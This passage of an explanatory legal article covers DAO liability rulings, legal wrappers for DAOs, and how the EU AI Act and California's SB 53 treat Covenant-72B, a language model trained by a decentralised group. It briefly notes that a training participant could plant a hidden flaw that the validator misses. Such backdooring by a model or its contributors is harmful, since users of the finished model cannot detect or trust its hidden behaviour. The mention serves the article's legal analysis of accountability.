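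The CFTC's definition of a member also creates a bad incentive, because a token holder who votes against an illegal proposal becomes a member while one who ignores every vote does not. Burns's reasoning avoids this problem, but only by exposing both holders to liability.

Judge Orrick had jurisdiction over the DAO partly because its token holders had voted while in the United States and its founders had promoted the platform from there. The defendants in *Fetch Compute v. Pon* will be better placed to contest jurisdiction if the plaintiffs cannot show similar connections to the United States.

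### Lido's investors

Lido pools its customers' Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes it in return for a share of the rewards. In 2023 Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido DAO for selling unregistered securities, along with four investment firms as its partners: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures. The firms were much easier to sue than Lido's three founders. One founder lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and nobody seemed to know where the third was.

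Lido DAO did not answer the lawsuit at first. Token holders then voted on a forum proposal, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, to fund a Delaware company called Dolphin CL, which would argue that Lido DAO was not a legal entity. The vote was itself a collective act, which was in tension with that argument. Dolphin told the court that Lido was autonomous software that ran without human management.

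Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Chhabria called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

Chhabria accepted as plausible, at that stage, Samuels's theory that only holders with enough tokens to participate meaningfully in running the business were partners. He let the claims against three investors proceed. Paradigm had allegedly guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more tokens. Robot Ventures had allegedly only bought tokens, so Chhabria dismissed the claim against it. Samuels can ask to bring that claim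 back if he finds evidence that the firm was more active.

This rule is fairer than the one in *Sarcuni* because it ties liability to influence, but it is harder to apply because nobody can say in advance how many tokens make participation meaningful. Chhabria expected that evidence might narrow the partnership to the founders or widen it to every holder. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, warns that people who buy tokens later could take on open-ended liability.

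| | *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | *Samuels v. Lido DAO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sued?** | Users who lost tokens in a hack | A regulator | Someone who lost money on tokens |
| **Who might be a member?** | Anyone holding a token | Holders who had voted | Perhaps only holders with real influence |
| **What did the judge decide?** | The case could continue | The DAO broke the law, but nobody contested the facts | The case could continue against three of four investors |

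None of these decisions followed a trial. In *Sarcuni* and *Samuels*, the judges assumed that the allegations were true and asked only whether they would support a claim. Van der Heyden told DL News that the Lido decision only let the case proceed and did not bind other judges. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* found that no court had yet ruled, after hearing evidence, that a DAO could be sued. That still seems to be true. The latest development listed in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is a law firm's bid in January 2025 to help lead the case for the investors.

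Still, the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that argues that many DAOs are not associations because their holders lack common objectives, concedes that the early court decisions have unanimously gone against it. Croke Fairchild's *DAOs as Legal Persons* (June 2026) describes *Sarcuni* as the leading authority on whether voters can be partners. A cautious holder should assume that voting carries some legal risk, especially if they have a large stake and their identity is public.

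### Four legal wrappers

A DAO can reduce its members' risk of personal liability by forming a legal entity. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* noted in 2023 that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming already had laws limiting liability for DAOs. In 2024 Wyoming created a legal form called the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) for groups of at least 100 members. A DUNA can run a business and pay people for their work, but it cannot distribute profits to its members. The DAO that governs the crypto exchange Uniswap voted to adopt this form in 2025.

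The Marshall Islands lets a DAO register as a for-profit or non-profit limited liability company. Its members can manage the company by token voting, but it must have a registered agent in the country. Foundations in Switzerland and the Cayman Islands do not need members, so token holders have no role in them unless the founding documents give them one.

The table gives the usual position, which the founding documents can often change.

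| | Who owes duties? | Who can remove the managers? | Who can sue or complain about them? | What do members risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming DUNA** | Administrators, mainly as the association's rules provide | Members | The association and its members | What they put in |
| **Marshall Islands DAO company** | Managers, though its agreement can waive most duties | Members, as the agreement provides | The company and its members | What they put in |
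| **Swiss foundation** | The board, to the foundation and its purpose | The board or the state supervisor | The foundation can sue; people with a legitimate interest can complain to the supervisor | Token holders are not members, so they may lack protection |
| **Cayman foundation company** | Directors, to the foundation company | Whoever its constitution names | The company, and others if the constitution allows | The same as in Switzerland |

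A Swiss foundation has the strongest outside oversight of the four legal forms, because a public official can step in if the board neglects the foundation's purpose. A Cayman foundation company without members must have at least one "supervisor", but the supervisor is a private person whom the founders can choose. The American and Marshallese forms rely on members to watch the managers, which is a weakness if only 4% of tokens vote.

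### What a wrapper costs

A legal wrapper gives claimants somebody to sue but also gives its administrators power over the members. An administrator who controls the bank account can delay or refuse a payment that members have approved, as a multisig's signers can. Being able to block a payment is useful if the payment is illegal, but members may have to go to court if the administrator is just being obstructive.

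The protection of a foundation is hard to combine with full control by token holders, though founders may want both. Dolphin argued that Lido could not be a partnership because separate entities already existed to support it. Chhabria was not persuaded, since those entities allegedly ran only a website and disclaimed any control over Lido. A foundation that only does minor tasks may therefore leave the people who make the real decisions exposed to liability.

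Lido, which now has several foundations, shows the difficulty. According to Lido's *Recap* (2026), token holders have exclusive authority over the treasury, and the DAO can oversee the foundations and intervene in them. The foundations publish annual financial statements. This arrangement makes the foundations more accountable to holders, but it also looks like evidence that holders jointly control a business. A DUNA handles this problem better because the voters are members of the entity. California's partnership law, as Burns quoted it, does not treat an association formed under another state's comparable statute as a partnership.

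Limiting members' liability shifts some of the losses to victims. If a wrapped DAO has $2 million and carelessly loses $55 million of other people's money, the victims can recover less than four cents on the dollar from it. Without the wrapper, they could pursue a rich partner for the rest. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* recommends insurance as well as a wrapper, and a legislature could make insurance a condition of limited liability. No wrapper protects people from claims over their own wrongdoing, so a developer who carelessly exposed a private key could still be personally liable.

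### A model with at least 70 contributors

People can also develop a model together without belonging to the same organisation. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that at least 70 participants trained over ordinary internet connections. The model has 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers work at Covenant AI, which left Bittensor soon afterwards, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

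The participants trained it in rounds:

1. Each participant started with the same version of the model and trained it on assigned text for about 20 minutes.
2. They compressed the resulting changes to less than a hundredth of their original size and uploaded them.
3. A validator tested whether a sample of the changes made the model better at predicting text. It then selected up to 20 participants' changes.
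4. Every participant downloaded the selected changes, averaged them and applied them to the model, so that they all began the next round with the same version.

Anyone could join without approval, but participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which ruled out most people. On average, about 24 participants submitted a set of changes in each round, and the validator accepted 17 of these sets. At the standard batch size, each accepted set covered about 11.8 million tokens (fragments of text). The run therefore combined roughly 93,000 sets of changes.

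This makes it very hard to blame one participant for a fault in the finished model. The blockchain records account numbers instead of names, and accounts can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues can give only a minimum number of participants. The validator checked for copied and low-quality work, but it might not have caught changes that improved the model's predictions while also planting a hidden flaw.

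Covenant-72B is probably not very dangerous by the standards of late 2026. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Who is responsible will matter more if the same method produces a much stronger model.

### How it compares with the legal thresholds

European and Californian rules use the amount of computation in training as a rough guide to a model's importance. A common estimate is:

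computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Covenant AI later fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens to make it useful in conversation, but this adds only about 1%.

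| Rule | Threshold | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| **European Commission guidelines:** a general-purpose AI model | 10²³ | 4.8 times the threshold |
| **EU AI Act:** presumed to pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About one twenty-first |
| **California's SB 53:** a frontier model | 10²⁶ | About one 210th |

Covenant-72B therefore counts as a general-purpose model in Europe, because it is large enough and generates text, but it is too small for the stricter rules in Europe and in SB 53, which cover matters such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, though Covenant-72B's scores give it little reason to.

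A successor to Covenant-72B with the same ratio of text to parameters would just about reach the next European threshold if it had 330 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. Dividing the work among more people wouldn't keep it below the threshold, because the thresholds apply to the total computation used for the model, not to each participant's share. If 70 participants did all the work on Covenant-72B, each contributed about 7 × 10²¹ operations on average, well below every threshold in the table.

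### Who is the developer?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free. The definition covers any "other body" as well as natural and legal persons, so a group that hasn't registered as a company might still be a provider.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. The parties that could count as the provider of Covenant-72B played very different roles.

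| Candidate | Role | Is it the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| **Covenant AI** | Led the design, ran the project and released the model | Almost certainly |
| **The participants** | Supplied computing power and submitted changes | Probably not |
| **The Opentensor Foundation** | Created the network that rewarded participants | Probably not |

Covenant AI's legal position is fairly clear because its team made the decisions that shaped the model. The team chose the training text and the design, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) when progress stalled, and put Covenant AI's name on the model. Participants could decide whether to join but had no say in what they were building.

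The argument for involving Bittensor is slightly better, because its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, co-authored the 2025 paper that introduced the scoring system. But paying for computing power and helping to invent a method are not the same as ordering a particular model. If they were, a cloud company or a university could become the provider of models it had never seen.

The answer would probably be the same for a larger model under SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A coordinator fits "initiated the training of" well. "Has trained" could conceivably cover participants too, but no court has yet decided how much of the work a person must do to have "trained" a model. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a token network could train a frontier model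 without any single organisation earning that much.

A future project could more plausibly leave nobody liable than this one. Token holders might choose the data by vote, anonymous programmers might write the code, and a program might publish the model without a company's name on it. The European guidelines close part of this gap. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. But if someone downloads an anonymous model for private use, regulators would have no provider to contact.

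Releasing a model openly reduces its provider's duties. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights under the Apache licence, which lets people use, change and share them freely. In the EU, the provider of an open model without systemic risk does not have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and other companies, or appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the guidelines, developers who charge for the model do not get these exemptions. Covenant-72B was free to download, but its developers stood to earn tokens from the subnet that trained it, and the guidelines do not clearly address this kind of income.

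The exemption from appointing a representative is awkward because a European regulator or an injured person would most want a local name and address when an open model comes from a loosely organised group abroad.

### Can anyone withdraw the weights?

The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Covenant AI could delete its own copies, and a site that hosts models could remove the public download, but the copies people had already downloaded would remain. The Apache licence's copyright grant is also irrevocable, so Covenant AI cannot withdraw that permission from people who comply with the licence.

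A recall would still have some effect on businesses, because regulators can order a company to stop selling a service built on the model, and most companies would obey. People who wanted the model for something illegal would be the least likely to comply. Covenant AI also released intermediate versions, so anyone with enough computing power could resume training from an earlier point and produce a variant not covered by any recall notice.

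### Where an injured person could claim

Fines under the AI Act and penalties under SB 53 go to public authorities, so they do not compensate anyone. Someone harmed by a jointly trained model would need to bring an ordinary legal claim, and the best defendant is usually whoever misused the model. If that person is anonymous or has no money, the next best defendant is a business that put the model into a product or service, because it is identifiable, has customers, and decided that the model was good enough for the purpose.

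A negligence claim against Covenant AI would be harder, particularly over lost money. Burns explained in *Sarcuni* that California law generally allows negligence claims for purely financial losses only if the parties have a "special relationship". bZx's users had one because the platform existed to serve them and had promised them security. A pensioner defrauded by a stranger using Covenant-72B has no such relationship with the company that trained it. This limit does not apply to physical injury, but the claimant would still have to show that careless development caused the harm, even though a criminal chose to misuse the model.

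Individual participants are hard to hold liable. Supplying computing power to a lawful project is not obviously careless, and their role does not look much like co-ownership of a business. There would be a stronger case against a participant who deliberately planted a flaw in the model, but a claimant would have to identify that person and prove what they did.

The claimant might instead argue that Bittensor is a partnership. Ordinary TAO holders have a good defence, because they had no vote on how the network was run. The people who hold the foundation's keys have a weaker one, although they could argue that they act for the foundation and not as partners. If Bittensor's planned governance system starts, the subnet owners and validators who review proposals will gain some control over the network, and with it some risk of liability. Lawyers may well advise them to form a legal wrapper first.

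Some claims will become easier in the EU from 9 December 2026, when member countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive. It covers software and lets people claim for certain kinds of harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Covenant-72B came out too early to be covered. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the developer of a future open model could argue that its work was not commercial. A company that earned tokens by training the model would find that hard to argue. A manufacturer that built the model into a product for sale could not use the exclusion, even if the model's developer could.
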